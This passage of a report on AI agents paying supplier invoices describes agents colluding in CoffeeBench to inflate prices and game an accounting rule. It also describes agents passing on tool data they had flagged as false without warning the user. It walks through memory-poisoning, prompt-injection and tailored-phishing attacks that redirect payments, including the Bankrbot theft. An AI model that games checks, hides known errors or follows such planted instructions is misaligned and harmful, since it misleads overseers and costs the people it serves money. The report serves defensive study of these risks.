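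How often a model rejects a false value also depends on what it can compare that value with. In web search, the 14 models adopted plausible false answers, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, 68% of the time on average. The rate fell to 37% for invented names and implausible numbers, and to 13% for answers that belonged to a different question, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor. Models also adopted more false answers about facts that change quickly than about facts that never change.

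False payment data is hard for a model to detect from memory. Exchange rates change all the time, so a model can remember roughly what a rate used to be but not what it is today, and a rate that is 2% too low looks normal. The account number of a Polish pump manufacturer has probably never appeared in the model's training data, and a false one looks much like the true one. Calculation errors are easier to catch because a model can redo the sum. *When Tools Lie* (2026), a test with mathematics problems, found that agents suffered most from false tool results when they had no verification step. In a payment, though, correct division still gives the wrong number of euros if the exchange rate is false.

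Detecting a problem may not change what the agent does. Yang and colleagues found cases in which a model questioned a result in its reasoning, and even stated the correct value, but then gave the user the false value without a warning. A later version of Wu and colleagues' study, *Sell Me This Stock*, describes a check that compared the tool's data with the model's own knowledge. For one leading model, the check flagged the manipulation in 99% to 100% of turns, yet its recommendations were no more suitable than before.

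Wu and colleagues suspect that basing answers faithfully on tool results, which makes a model a good agent, also makes it follow false data. In their first study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made unsuitable recommendations in 93% of turns, the highest share of any model, while Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, had the lowest share, at 65%. This result doesn't support the hope that greater capability alone will fix the problem. It also doesn't show that capability makes agents more likely to follow false data, because the models also differ in their training and made unsuitable recommendations at different rates even with correct data.

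Ordinary software can already find a mismatch between a forged invoice and the vendor master file. If someone has changed the file as well, a stronger model might still help the manufacturer by finding other traces, such as a recent edit to the supplier's record, but only if its tools let it see the file's history.

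## Changed bank details and fake supplier records

The payee's account number is the most valuable field for an outsider to corrupt. A false one in the vendor master file diverts every payment in full until somebody notices, whereas an outsider gains nothing from a false price or exchange rate without the supplier's help.

Scams that redirect a genuine payment in this way cost victims in Britain £41.3 million in 2025, according to figures from the banking trade body UK Finance cited in *Why invoice fraud remains a business risk as payments go digital* (Salvador, 2026). Businesses and other organisations lost £28 million of this, 13% less than the year before.

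### The Baltimore case

In early 2025, the City of Baltimore sent about $1.5 million to a fraudster who had changed a supplier's bank details. City employees handled the requests, but an AI agent with the same permissions could have made the same mistakes.

CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds* summarises the city inspector general's report. The fraudster began in December 2024 by submitting a fake supplier contact form in Workday, the online system that holds the city's supplier accounts. According to the inspector general's findings in Baltimore Brew (2025), one accounts payable employee verified the form without confirming the name and email address. The employee then accepted a fraudulent voided cheque as proof of a new bank account, which Workday added to the supplier's record. A second employee approved another change of account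 and later did not recall viewing the cheque.

The city sent two payments to the fraudster's account. The Baltimore Banner reported that the receiving bank raised the alarm because the company's name did not match the account holder's. Of the $1.52 million, the city recovered $721,236 and is still missing $803,384.

A deputy comptroller said that the employees had broken no city policy, since the fraudster had submitted all the documents required to change an account. The inspector general found that the department lacked policies and procedures for verifying suppliers, according to Security Boulevard's *Scammer Spoofs a City Supplier, Steals $1.5 Million From Baltimore* (2025). The employees could therefore have followed city policy without verifying the supplier, and an AI agent following the same policy could also have sent the money.

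Baltimore had already lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to similar schemes. In one earlier case, which CBS News also covered, a receiving bank flagged a diverted payment and returned the money. In January 2021 the fraudster asked the city to switch to a third bank and sent a letter and a voided cheque. Someone claiming to be the supplier's chief financial officer also phoned about the change. The call did not verify the request because the city had not placed it to a number already on file. Two days later, the city paid $376,213. By the time the bank froze the account, only $38,730 remained.

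### Routes into the supplier's record

The German manufacturer's agent could end up paying a false account in several ways. In the simplest, someone sends an email in the Polish supplier's name that announces a change of bank, and attaches a letter with the new account number. The agent sees a plausible message and a letter that agrees with it, but the fraud works only if the agent has permission to edit bank details. A careful clerk might notice an extra character in the sender's domain, or an account number that begins with LT, for Lithuania, when the supplier has always banked in Poland. An agent could notice these things only if its tools show it the sender's full address and the old account number.

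If the fraudster controls the supplier's real mailbox, the address is correct and the message can continue an existing conversation. Security Magazine's *The Rise of Vendor Fraud* (2025) describes a company that came within one signature of losing $1.2 million this way. An intruder in the mailbox of a supplier's chief executive found a genuine invoice and used it to trick the supplier's bank into opening an account. The request to send the money there passed all the paying company's internal checks. The story comes from an industry author and gives no names, but this kind of fraud would be hard for a human or an AI to detect from the email. An agent would again need permission to edit bank details before it could act on the request, and a clerk might have only the timing of the request as a warning sign.

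A fraudster with a stolen or falsely registered login to a supplier portal can enter the new account number directly. The agent may then see no message about the change, only a recently updated supplier record. If portal changes take effect automatically, the fraud can work even if the agent only has permission to pay. A clerk who opened the record's history might see that someone had added a new contact person shortly before the new account.

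An agent with permission to edit the file can also update it without anyone requesting a change, by copying in a new account number from an invoice. A clerk would probably ask why a number that had worked for years had changed, but a fraudster can supply an explanation in advance. In a test case from *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), the agent has to list fraudulent invoices, but a planted note explains some mismatched account numbers as leftovers from a bank migration. An agent that believes the note will leave genuine warnings out of its report.

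An employee who can edit the vendor master file can change a supplier's account number just before a payment run and restore it afterwards. The agent finds an approved invoice and an account number in the usual place, and pays without exceeding its permissions. Comparing the payment with the file won't reveal anything until the employee changes the number back. A clerk would have to check the edit history, where two changes within a few days should stand out.

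Finally, a fraudster can get the company to add a fake supplier by giving consistent forged documents to an agent that has permission to create suppliers. The Journal of Accountancy advises companies to confirm that a supplier is real before adding it, and to look out for post office boxes listed as addresses. A clerk might also notice that a company with an impressive website registered its domain only last month.

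If a fraudster invents a supplier instead of changing a real one's bank details, no real supplier will complain about a missing payment. The fraudster still has to get an invoice approved, which is easier for vague services than for pump housings that a warehouse must count. A duplicate record for the Polish supplier avoids that difficulty, since an agent could match an invoice for real housings to the duplicate and pay the wrong account. But the real supplier would then complain, and a clerk might notice the two nearly identical names before that.

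### False payment details in an agent's memory

Some agents have a long-term memory, made up of notes that the software saves in one session and shows to the language model in later ones. A false note about the Polish supplier's "new payment address" can divert money even if the vendor master file is correct. This works only if the agent can write to its memory, which few companies would think of as a financial permission, and can choose the account when it pays. If the payment software takes account numbers only from the vendor master file, the note cannot change where the money goes.

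*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack that plants false history in an agent's memory. The target was ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that can trade cryptocurrency. On the chat service Discord, the attacker sent a message containing a fake conversation history, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question but saved the whole message. When another user later asked the agent to transfer cryptocurrency, this time on X, it retrieved the false history and sent the funds to the attacker's address. The transfer took place on a test network, where the currency has no real value.

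Asking the user for confirmation helped little. According to Princeton University's account of the research, the agent asked for permission but still offered the attacker's address as the default. A user who doesn't know the correct address can't catch the error. Additional training worked better in one test, cutting the success rate of memory attacks on a small Qwen model from 85% to 1.7%. That test used single-step tasks, and all the models in the study are now old.

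An attacker can plant false records in an agent's memory without direct access to it. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes how an ordinary user can do this through queries, and the attack in *InjecMEM* (2026) takes a single interaction.

In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models as personal assistants that handled email, shopping, bank transfers and other errands. In 36 of the attacks, instructions hidden in material the agent read were meant to make the agent save a malicious note and act on it later. The researchers then opened five new sessions and made a request on the same subject in each.

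| Language model | Attacks in which the agent saved the note (of 36) | Attacks in which it later acted on the note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 8 |
| GLM-5 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 | 19 |

Altogether, the agents acted on 48 of the 61 notes they saved, and they were about as likely to do so in the fifth session as in the first. When agents didn't act on a note, they usually hadn't saved it. Xu and colleagues also told three of the models that they could inspect and correct their memory, but none removed or amended an entry.

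GLM-5 acted on fewer than half of its saved notes. It didn't detect the false entries in its memory, but it often asked for confirmation before contacting an address that looked external. This check is less useful for bank transfers, because a supplier's account is always external and a false account number looks much like a real one.

The set-up favoured the attacker in some ways. The software included an instruction for agents to apply saved preferences without confirmation, and in a second framework the attack's success rates against four of the models fell to between 3% and 28%. Real users would also return to the subject of a planted note less often than the experimenters did, but this is less reassuring for accounts payable, where the agent may pay the same supplier every month.

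Stored instructions can also interfere with the checks around a payment. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used stored instructions to make agents run tools in the wrong order in 53% to 69% of trials, depending on the model and framework. An agent making a payment could, for example, send the money before checking the account.

### The confused deputy

The fraudster who emails the manufacturer has no permission to edit the vendor master file, but the agent does. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own permission on behalf of someone who has none. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, traces the term to a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. In Hardy's example, a compiler (a program that translates code) could write to a folder that also held the operator's billing records. A user without access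 to those records told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem formally. Let *R* be the set of permissions, written as pairs of a party and a resource. An agent that uses a resource *s* at someone's request is a confused deputy if

(requester, *s*) ∉ *R* and (agent, *s*) ∈ *R*.

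In the paper's example, an employee who isn't allowed to see the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks up the salaries with its own access. The definition assumes that the requester is a logged-in user, but it can be extended to an outsider who sends an email. In the Polish supplier example, *s* is the record of the supplier's bank details. A system that checks only the agent's permission will allow the change.

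*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that software should check whose authority the agent is acting on each time it uses a tool. This would stop an emailed change request if the rules gave emails no authority to alter bank details. It would help less against a stolen portal login, because suppliers may request changes to their own accounts and the system would mistake the fraudster for the supplier. A fraudulent insider would also pass the check if they had permission to edit the record.

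People can be confused deputies too, as Baltimore's employees were when they changed the account for the fraudster. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents based on language models particularly susceptible to this problem, because developers generally don't train the models to question a user's authority.

### Documented losses, demonstrations and scenarios

In May 2026, an attacker used the chatbot Grok to trigger a transfer by Bankrbot, an AI agent connected to a cryptocurrency wallet. According to the security company Giskard (2026), the attacker asked Grok on X to translate a Morse code message that contained an order to send 3 billion DRB tokens, and Bankrbot treated the translation as a valid command. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the value at $150,000 to $200,000. Giskard reports that about 80% of the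 funds came back after the token's community identified the attacker.

Bankrbot was a confused deputy, but the attack did not involve a supplier's record or an accounts payable department. There appears to be no public case in which a company lost money because an AI agent accepted a supplier's false bank details. Outsiders might find such a case hard to recognise, since the company could report it as ordinary invoice fraud.

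Researchers have demonstrated parts of the attack. Besides the transfers on test networks, Patlan and colleagues got their own ElizaOS agent to send them real cryptocurrency by asking for it in a reply on X. *GreyZone* (2026) includes a test of whether a note on an invoice can make a banking assistant redirect a payment from the registered supplier to another customer.

Other accounts describe imagined scenarios. *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, from Eftsure, a company that sells payment security, describes an agent that reads an instruction in an invoice's notes field, changes the supplier's account and pays. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a similar attack on a small business whose agent settles invoices below £1,000, and calls the example hypothetical. The demonstrations make both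 scenarios plausible, but neither scenario shows how often such attacks happen.

### Do agents make this fraud worse?

An agent could process a request to change bank details and pay the new account within minutes, whereas two days passed between the request and the payment in Baltimore's 2021 case. A company can remove much of the added risk by holding payments after a change of account.

Uniform behaviour is harder to deal with. An email that fools one clerk may not fool another, but copies of an agent with the same model and instructions are likely to respond to it in the same way. A fraudster can also pay for access to the model and test emails on it first.

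In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) automated this kind of practice. One language model wrote phishing emails, and another revised the first model's instructions based on how the target agent responded. The software kept a revision only if it made the agent do worse. All six agents had caught every phishing email from existing public collections, but four did much worse against the tailored emails. On a scale from 0 (safest) to 1 (worst), Qwen3.7-Plus's score rose from 0.12 with the first instructions to 0.95 with the final ones.

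Tan and colleagues then used what they had learned to write one general set of instructions and tested the resulting emails on nine other agents. Four of the agents caught fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%. The experiment scored the agents' chosen actions and draft replies to emails seeking things like passwords and access tokens, so it doesn't give a rate for changed bank details.

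An agent may also lack the unease that makes a clerk stop and ask a colleague, though the results on this are mixed. The agents caught emails that relied on urgency or authority more easily than emails that seemed to continue an existing task. When Tan and colleagues rewrote the general instructions to use urgency and authority, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught every email. Agents like these might therefore resist a fake chief executive who demands immediate payment but accept a friendly note about new bank details for next month's invoice.

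Agents' failure rates are hard to compare with people's. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites failure rates of about 9% to 20% for people in simulated phishing tests, and reports rates above 97% for email agents. But the researchers had optimised the agents' instructions to make the agents fail, so the agents' rates describe a badly configured agent rather than a typical one.

There is also evidence that agents could reduce this fraud. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 caught every tailored email, including those developed against other models, and never complied. The samples were small, but the result shows that not all agents are susceptible to these emails.

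Agents could also apply checks more consistently than people do. In Baltimore, one employee did not confirm a name and email address, and another did not recall viewing a cheque. Software can perform such checks on every request, however busy the department is, but this doesn't require a language model. Ordinary software would be more predictable for checks with a clear right answer. Baltimore would also have needed to write the rules first.

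How easily a fraudster can redirect a payment depends largely on the agent's permissions. RUSI distinguishes between authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details and wider discretion to choose recipients. If the payment software limits the agent to the first, no email, invoice or stored note can make the agent pay a new account directly. The fraudster must first get the false account number into the vendor master file through an employee, a portal login or another agent that can edit the file.

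## Wrong prices and exchange rates, and suppliers who cheat

When a price or an exchange rate is wrong, the payment still goes to the account on file, so the supplier usually gains. The supplier may have done nothing wrong except keep quiet about the extra money.

There are exceptions. If the manufacturer asks its bank to deliver zloty and the bank sets the exchange rate, a rate that is bad for the manufacturer benefits the bank. An employee who raises a contract price may be splitting the extra money with the supplier. In financial markets, where anyone can trade at the published price, a stranger can also profit from a false one.

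### What a wrong rate costs

The German manufacturer's agent divides the debt of 430,000 zloty by the exchange rate, so a rate with too few zloty per euro makes the payment too large:

*overpayment = amount owed × (true rate ÷ false rate − 1)*

If the amount owed is 100,000 euros and the feed shows 4.10 zloty per euro instead of 4.30, the overpayment is 100,000 × (4.30 ÷ 4.10 − 1), or 4,878 euros. A negative result would mean that the supplier receives too little.

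| Error | Rate used | Payment in euros | Difference in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Last week's rate | 4.25 | 101,176 | +1,176 |
| Wrong rate in the feed | 4.10 | 104,878 | +4,878 |
| Two digits swapped | 4.03 | 106,700 | +6,700 |
| Decimal point one place too far right | 43.0 | 10,000 | −90,000 |
| Decimal point one place too far left | 0.43 | 1,000,000 | +900,000 |
| Inverted quotation | 0.2326 | 1,849,000 | +1,749,000 |

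The last error comes from misreading a correct exchange rate. Some sources quote the rate in euros per zloty, which is about 0.2326. An agent that mistakes this for zloty per euro pays 1.849 million euros for 1,000 pump housings. Errors that cause underpayment do less damage to the payer, because a company can't underpay by more than it owes.

Misread units cause similar errors. Central banks often quote currencies whose unit is worth little, such as the yen and the forint, per 100 units, so an agent that reads the figure as the price of one unit overstates the currency's value by a factor of 100. Similarly, if an agent records the price of a box of ten seals as the price of one seal and uses it in a purchase order, the three-way match will accept an invoice that charges ten times too much.

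Ordinary software can catch most large exchange-rate errors by comparing the new rate with yesterday's, since major currencies rarely move by more than a few percent in a day. An out-of-date rate is harder to spot because it was correct recently. If the zloty has weakened from 4.25 to 4.30 since the agent's software saved the rate, the manufacturer overpays by 1,176 euros, and if it has strengthened, the supplier receives too little. Over many invoices these errors partly cancel out, unless the currency keeps moving in one direction or the supplier can influence the day of payment. The best protection is a date and time attached to every rate. A rate that hasn't changed for days may be out of date, but rates also stay the same at weekends and on public holidays.

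### Feeds that failed

On the evening of 1 January 2024, with currency markets closed for the holiday, Google showed a false collapse in the Polish zloty. The Star's *Google glitch undervalues Poland’s zloty by a fifth* (2024) gives a rate of up to 5.20 zloty per euro. TVN24's *Google Poland issues statement regarding zloty exchange rates turmoil* (2024) gives 5.73, 32% above the previous Friday's rate. Poland's central bank called Google's rate "fictitious". When trading resumed shortly after 11 p.m., a euro cost about 4.34 zloty.

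Drop (2024), an undersecretary of state at the Polish finance ministry, wrote in reply to a member of parliament that Google's exchange rates came from Morningstar, a financial data company. Google does not verify data from outside providers, and both Google and its providers disclaim liability for errors. TVN24 reported that Google Poland told the government it had displayed the data exactly as the provider delivered it. Google Poland temporarily stopped displaying the data.

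At 5.20 zloty per euro, the manufacturer's agent would have sent the Polish supplier 82,692 euros, about 17,300 too little, and the supplier would soon have complained. At the same rate, a Polish company that owed a German one 100,000 euros would have paid 520,000 zloty instead of about 434,000, and might not have been told about the error.

Malaysia had the same problem twice within six weeks. *BNM Claims Google Published Inaccurate MYR Exchange Rates* (Business Today, 2024) reports that Google showed 6.24 ringgit per dollar on 5 February, when banks traded between 4.7480 and 4.7630. *BNM to engage with Google over ringgit exchange rate misreporting* (Free Malaysia Today, 2024) reports that it showed 4.98 on 15 March, which Malaysia's central bank said did not reflect actual trading. The February rate was about 31% too high and would have failed almost any plausibility check. The March rate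 was within 5% of the real rates of the month before, so software that blocked only jumps of more than 10% would probably have accepted it.

Google again blamed a third party. It said that it provides exchange rates for information only and advised people to check official sources, such as the central bank's website, before making financial decisions (Free Malaysia Today, *Google Malaysia says sorry over erroneous USD-ringgit exchange rate*, 2024). An agent that looks up a rate on the web may receive only the number, without that advice. None of these accounts mentions anyone who paid an invoice at a false rate.

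A false exchange rate led to trades at Synthetix, a platform for digital tokens that track currencies and other assets. According to Synthetix's own account, the platform took prices from several commercial data services, and one of them began intermittently reporting a price for the Korean won that was 1,000 times too high. The platform's oracle, the program that passes outside prices to a blockchain, normally discarded outliers. However, an earlier outage had left it with only two sources for the won, and nobody had noticed. The oracle averaged the two prices, which produced a price about 500 times too high.

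A trading bot exploited the error by trading in and out of the won token, and made a paper profit of over $1 billion in less than an hour. Shome (2019), in *Synthetix Lost 37 Million sETH in an Oracle Attack*, noted that so few people traded the tokens that nobody could calculate their value in ordinary money. The company's chief technology officer stopped the oracle, which halted all trading, and the bot's owner agreed to reverse the trades in exchange for a reward.

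Nobody set out to corrupt the price of the won, but a bot exploited the error. A supplier has less opportunity to exploit a wrong exchange rate when it is paid by invoice, because it usually can't choose the minute of payment. But an agent that buys and sells all day at published prices is about as exposed to such errors as Synthetix was.

### Comparing two sources

A company can protect itself from a bad feed by having its software check the rate against a second source before each payment. If the two rates differ by more than a set tolerance, the software holds the payment. Otherwise, the agent pays.

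With a tolerance of 1%, the lowest false rate that passes against a true rate of 4.30 is 4.257. At that rate the manufacturer pays 101,010 euros, so the check caps the loss at about 1,010 euros per invoice. The cap depends on the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Largest overpayment on 100,000 euros | Stops last week's 4.25? | Stops the false 4.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 503 | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 1,010 | Yes | Yes |
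| 2% | 2,041 | No | Yes |
| 5% | 5,263 | No | No |

These caps work only if the second source is correct and gets its data from a different provider than the first. On New Year's Day 2024, Google was one of several websites showing the false zloty rate.

A very small tolerance also causes problems, because even uncorrupted sources differ. Market rates change throughout the day, while Poland's central bank publishes an average. Software that compares the two with a tolerance of 0.1% will delay many correct payments. The company can avoid most of these delays by naming a source and a date in the contract, for instance the central bank's average rate on the day of payment. The agent's rate should then match that rate exactly.

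Comparing two sources can reveal a disagreement but not which source is wrong. If one gives 4.30 and the other 4.10, averaging them to 4.20 reduces the error but still causes an overpayment of 2,381 euros. Synthetix's oracle made the same mistake on a much larger scale. With three sources, the software can use the middle value, which stays close to the truth as long as only one source is badly wrong. It also needs a rule for when one of the three is missing, and the safest is to stop paying until a person has checked the data.

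Errors smaller than the tolerance still get through. Over 50 invoices, a rate that is always 1% too low costs the manufacturer about 50,500 euros. A faulty feed is unlikely to be wrong by the same amount every time. But if a dishonest supplier prints an exchange rate on its invoices and the agent uses that rate, the supplier can exploit this tolerance just as it can exploit a price tolerance.

### Prices that honest sellers change

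An agent can check an exchange rate against a published one, but many goods and services have no official price. Agentic Commerce Bench, Srivastava and Paul's simulation of small online purchases, includes twenty classes of misconduct in four families. In the first, a payment breaks a clear rule, for example by exceeding the agent's spending limit. In the second, each payment is allowed but the pattern is suspicious, as when someone splits a large payment into several small ones. The third covers genuine sellers who take more than they should, and the fourth covers problems in the agent itself, such as obeying a hidden instruction.

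A class of fraud that the detection software flags no more often than honest purchases is one it can't really detect. Eight of the twenty classes were in this position at the setting mentioned earlier, which allowed false alarms in up to 10% of honest sessions and produced them in 6.5%. Four of the eight involved genuine sellers:

| What the seller does | Share of sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| Charges more than its listed price | 3% |
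| Charges this buyer more than others | 6% |
| Adds a fee for nothing | 0% |
| Reveals extra charges step by step | 43% |
| Exploits repeated payment attempts | 100% |
| Takes the full price and delivers a cheaper version | 4% |

The detector did well when it had something definite to compare. It caught every case in which an agent's claimed identity differed from its authenticated one, and 90% of payments over the spending limit. It caught only 6% of substituted payees and also did badly with sellers' prices.

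Overcharging was hard to distinguish from normal variation in honest prices, which exceeded 1.15 times the quote in 14.6% of purchases and reached as high as 2.10 times. The price tolerance that met the 10% limit was 1.45 times the quote. Catching more of the overcharging would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate purchases. The tolerance may not fully explain why overcharging was missed, since some overcharges exceeded it. The detector combined several signals before flagging a session, so a high price alone may not have been enough.

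Across all classes of fraud, the detector caught 26% of cases when allowed to flag 1% of honest sessions, 44% when allowed 5% or 10%, and 69% when allowed 20%. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate. Human review of the extra alarms isn't practical at this scale, because each review costs far more than the typical payment of less than a cent.

The traffic is synthetic and is based on real payments by only six agents, one of which made 81.6% of them. Each class has only 23 to 46 test sessions, so the difference between 3% and 6% in the table is not meaningful. Both researchers work for Gordon AI, a payments firm, and have an interest in showing that agents' payments need new protection, but most of the bad results are for their own detector.

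Srivastava and Paul expect some of this to improve with checkout systems that tie each order to a quote, so that software can compare the two, but they haven't tested this. The manufacturer's purchase orders already provide this protection, and its goods receipts would often reveal a cheaper version if warehouse workers check the quality as well as the quantity.

### When traders make the reference price

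Where there is no contract, an agent can compare a seller's price with what other buyers pay. Srivastava and Paul favour this because a seller has to change an advertised price for every buyer. The comparison is less reliable in a small market, where a few firms can produce the prices that others rely on.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated a coffee trade in which AI agents ran two farms, two roasters and two retailers. In one experiment, the agents running the roasters were told to make $8,000 of profit in 30 days or lose their position. When agents based on GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, they sold each other a kilogram of green coffee at $12,000, about 1,700 times its cost. Each booked the sale as profit and listed the coffee it had bought as an asset at the inflated price.

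An accounting rule that marked unsold stock down to market prices made such trades much rarer. Between these two agents, they occurred in one run out of three instead of all three. The rule set the market price at the median of recent sales, up to a fixed ceiling, and excluded trades between firms that had each sold to the other. When no recent sales qualified, it used the ceiling as the market price.

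The agents then manipulated the market price. Before the end of the run, they stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers and sold their stock to each other at the highest price the rule would accept. Without retail sales, there was no lower price to mark the coffee down to. As at Synthetix, the weakness was in how the system behaved without its usual data.

These agents were inflating their own results, not overcharging a customer, but a buyer that used the same market price as its reference would have overpaid. The scheme also needed a willing partner, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, running the second roaster under the same pressure, refused every inflated trade. Adding one sentence to the agents' instructions, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, eliminated the inflated trades.

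### A simulated year among dishonest suppliers

A purchasing agent has to judge suppliers as well as prices, and that includes judging whether a supplier will deliver what it has sold. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this over a simulated year. Each agent started with 100,000 yuan, ran up to four online shops, and bought its stock by negotiating with suppliers in a chat. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 cheated, and the supplier list did not show which ones.

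A fixed program set every supplier's prices and decided whether the supplier accepted an offer, while a language model only worded the messages. An agent therefore couldn't talk a supplier into selling below its minimum price, and every agent faced the same market. Fan and colleagues ran 18 model set-ups five times each. They are from Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested.

Each dishonest supplier used one of five scams:

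| Scam | What the agent sees | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Membership fee | For 1,000 yuan, prices at about 30% of the normal level | The member prices never arrive |
| Future discount | A promise that the next order will cost 20% to 40% of the normal price | The next order starts from the same quote as before |
| False urgency | A last batch, a coming price rise or rival buyers | The pressure is invented, and the supplier barely lowers its price |
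| Short delivery | An ordinary offer at an honest price | The supplier ships 60% to 70% of the quantity paid for |
| Defective stock | An ordinary offer at an honest price | Customers return at least 40% of the defective goods |

The suppliers behind the first three scams also had a higher minimum price, on average about 22% above that of an honest supplier. Their opening quotes were no different from honest ones, but with each counter-offer they lowered their price by only about 1% to 2% of the normal price, compared with 4% to 10% for honest suppliers. An agent that accepts the first quote can't observe this difference. The suppliers who shipped too little or sent defective goods bargained like honest ones, so an agent couldn't detect them from the negotiation.

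Claude Opus 4.7 sent the smallest share of its order spending to dishonest suppliers, 0.12%, and Qwen3.5-Plus sent the largest, 20.11%. Spending spread evenly over all suppliers would have put the share at about 26%. For 15 of the 18 set-ups, the standard deviation across runs was larger than the average, so the exact ranking is unreliable. GLM 5.2 sent 1.99% at its high reasoning setting and 19.68% at its maximum setting, which does not support the idea that more reasoning protects a buyer.

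The agents were good at turning down the most obvious pitch, the membership fee, which they paid only three times in 90 simulated years. Defective stock accounted for 53.4% of the money that reached dishonest suppliers, and short deliveries accounted for the next largest share.

An agent using GPT-5.5 ordered 150 packs of ibuprofen at 112 yuan each and received only 103. It had paid for all 150, so each pack it received cost 163 yuan. The arrival notice gave the correct number, but no message showed it next to the quantity ordered, and the agent never compared the two. A three-way match makes this comparison, but it would have come too late here because buyers in the simulation pay in full when they place the order. The German manufacturer pays only after the goods arrive, so its software would detect the shortfall before payment.

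Defective stock was harder to catch because an agent could check the return record and still be misled. The same GPT-5.5 agent bought 12 smartphones and checked their return record before ordering more. The record showed four sold and none returned, so the agent ordered another 20 at a higher price, citing the "clean return history". The record was accurate, but returns took three to seven days to arrive, and ten days later half of the units sold from that batch were coming back.

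Repeat orders made the losses worse. Of the agents' 1,141 deals with dishonest suppliers, 943 were for an item that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. Some of the later orders came before any sign of trouble, so not all of them were careless. But in 17 of the 18 set-ups, dishonest suppliers accounted for a larger share of concluded negotiations late in the year than early in it, so the agents apparently didn't use their experience to drop bad suppliers.

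An agent's own purchase history can also mislead it when it uses the best price it has got from a supplier as the target for its next order. This target is sensible if the supplier is honest. But if the supplier has inflated its minimum price, the history contains only inflated prices, and paying the lowest of them again looks like a success.

The most profitable agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. It turned 100,000 yuan into 1.43 million, but 18.48% of its order spending, an average of 689,000 yuan per run, went to dishonest suppliers. It ordered from 31.7% of the dishonest suppliers it contacted, compared with 4.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

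GPT-5.6 Sol could afford to buy from dishonest suppliers because the scams left room for profit. One health supplement in the simulation sold for about 200 yuan. Honest and dishonest suppliers both opened at about 150 yuan, but an honest one would go as low as 101, while a dishonest one with an inflated minimum would go no lower than 110. A shop that bought from the dishonest supplier could still resell the product at a good margin. Suppliers that shipped too little still sent most of the goods, so the model lost less than the 18.48% of its money that went to cheats. It also traded on a large scale, with 282 orders a year against 74 for Claude Opus 4.7, and the profit on the rest of its business more than covered the losses.

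A company that judges its purchasing agent by profit alone could easily miss fraud on this scale. But high earnings were possible with much less fraud. Anthropic's Fable 5 finished second with 805,000 yuan and sent only 3.46% of its spending to dishonest suppliers. Like Claude Opus 4.7, it never accepted an opening quote without bargaining.

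## What signatures and source rules can prove

GPT-5.6 Sol had permission to make every one of its purchases from dishonest suppliers. Permission is one of three things a company may want to establish about a payment. The others are that the payment details came from a source the company accepts, such as the vendor master file, and that the details are true. Each can hold or fail separately, as some possible payments to the Polish supplier show:

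| What happens | Authorised? | Account number from the vendor master file? | Account number true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays an approved invoice using a forged number printed on it | Yes | No | No |
| The agent does the same, but the number is the supplier's genuine new one | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent uses the number on file, which an employee has secretly changed | Yes | Yes | No |
| An intruder releases a correct payment before anyone has approved it | No | Yes | Yes |

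Digital signatures mainly help to establish authorisation, and provenance rules to establish the source.

### How AP2 records an authorisation

A digital signature is a code computed from a document's contents using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the document and that nobody has changed it since. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digital signatures to show that a user authorised an agent's purchase.

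The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate authorises the purchase, and a payment mandate authorises the payment for it. Either can set limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find (an open mandate) or cover one specific purchase (a closed mandate). Older descriptions of AP2 mention intent, cart and payment mandates. These belong to version 0.1, according to the documentation of FARIGATE, a product that verifies agents' payments.

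Suppose the manufacturer's agent has to buy seals from a web shop with the company card while the purchasing manager is busy elsewhere:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, with limits such as the type of seal and a maximum of 2,000 euros. The manager reads and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software without a language model. Both mandates name the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
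2. The agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed checkout document with the items and prices.
3. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate with its own key. Both contain the checkout document's hash, a short code computed from the document that would change if anyone edited it.
4. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the firm that supplies the card details. The provider, and the card network if it takes part, check the signatures and the manager's payment limits. If everything is in order, the provider releases a payment credential.
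5. The shop checks that the hash matches the document it sent and that the basket is within the manager's limits. Its payment processor checks that the credential is meant for this purchase.
6. The shop and the processor each return a receipt.

If the manager is present, she sees the final basket and signs the closed mandates herself, so the open ones are unnecessary. The checks may also use a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's key. The shop then relies on the provider to have obtained the user's consent.

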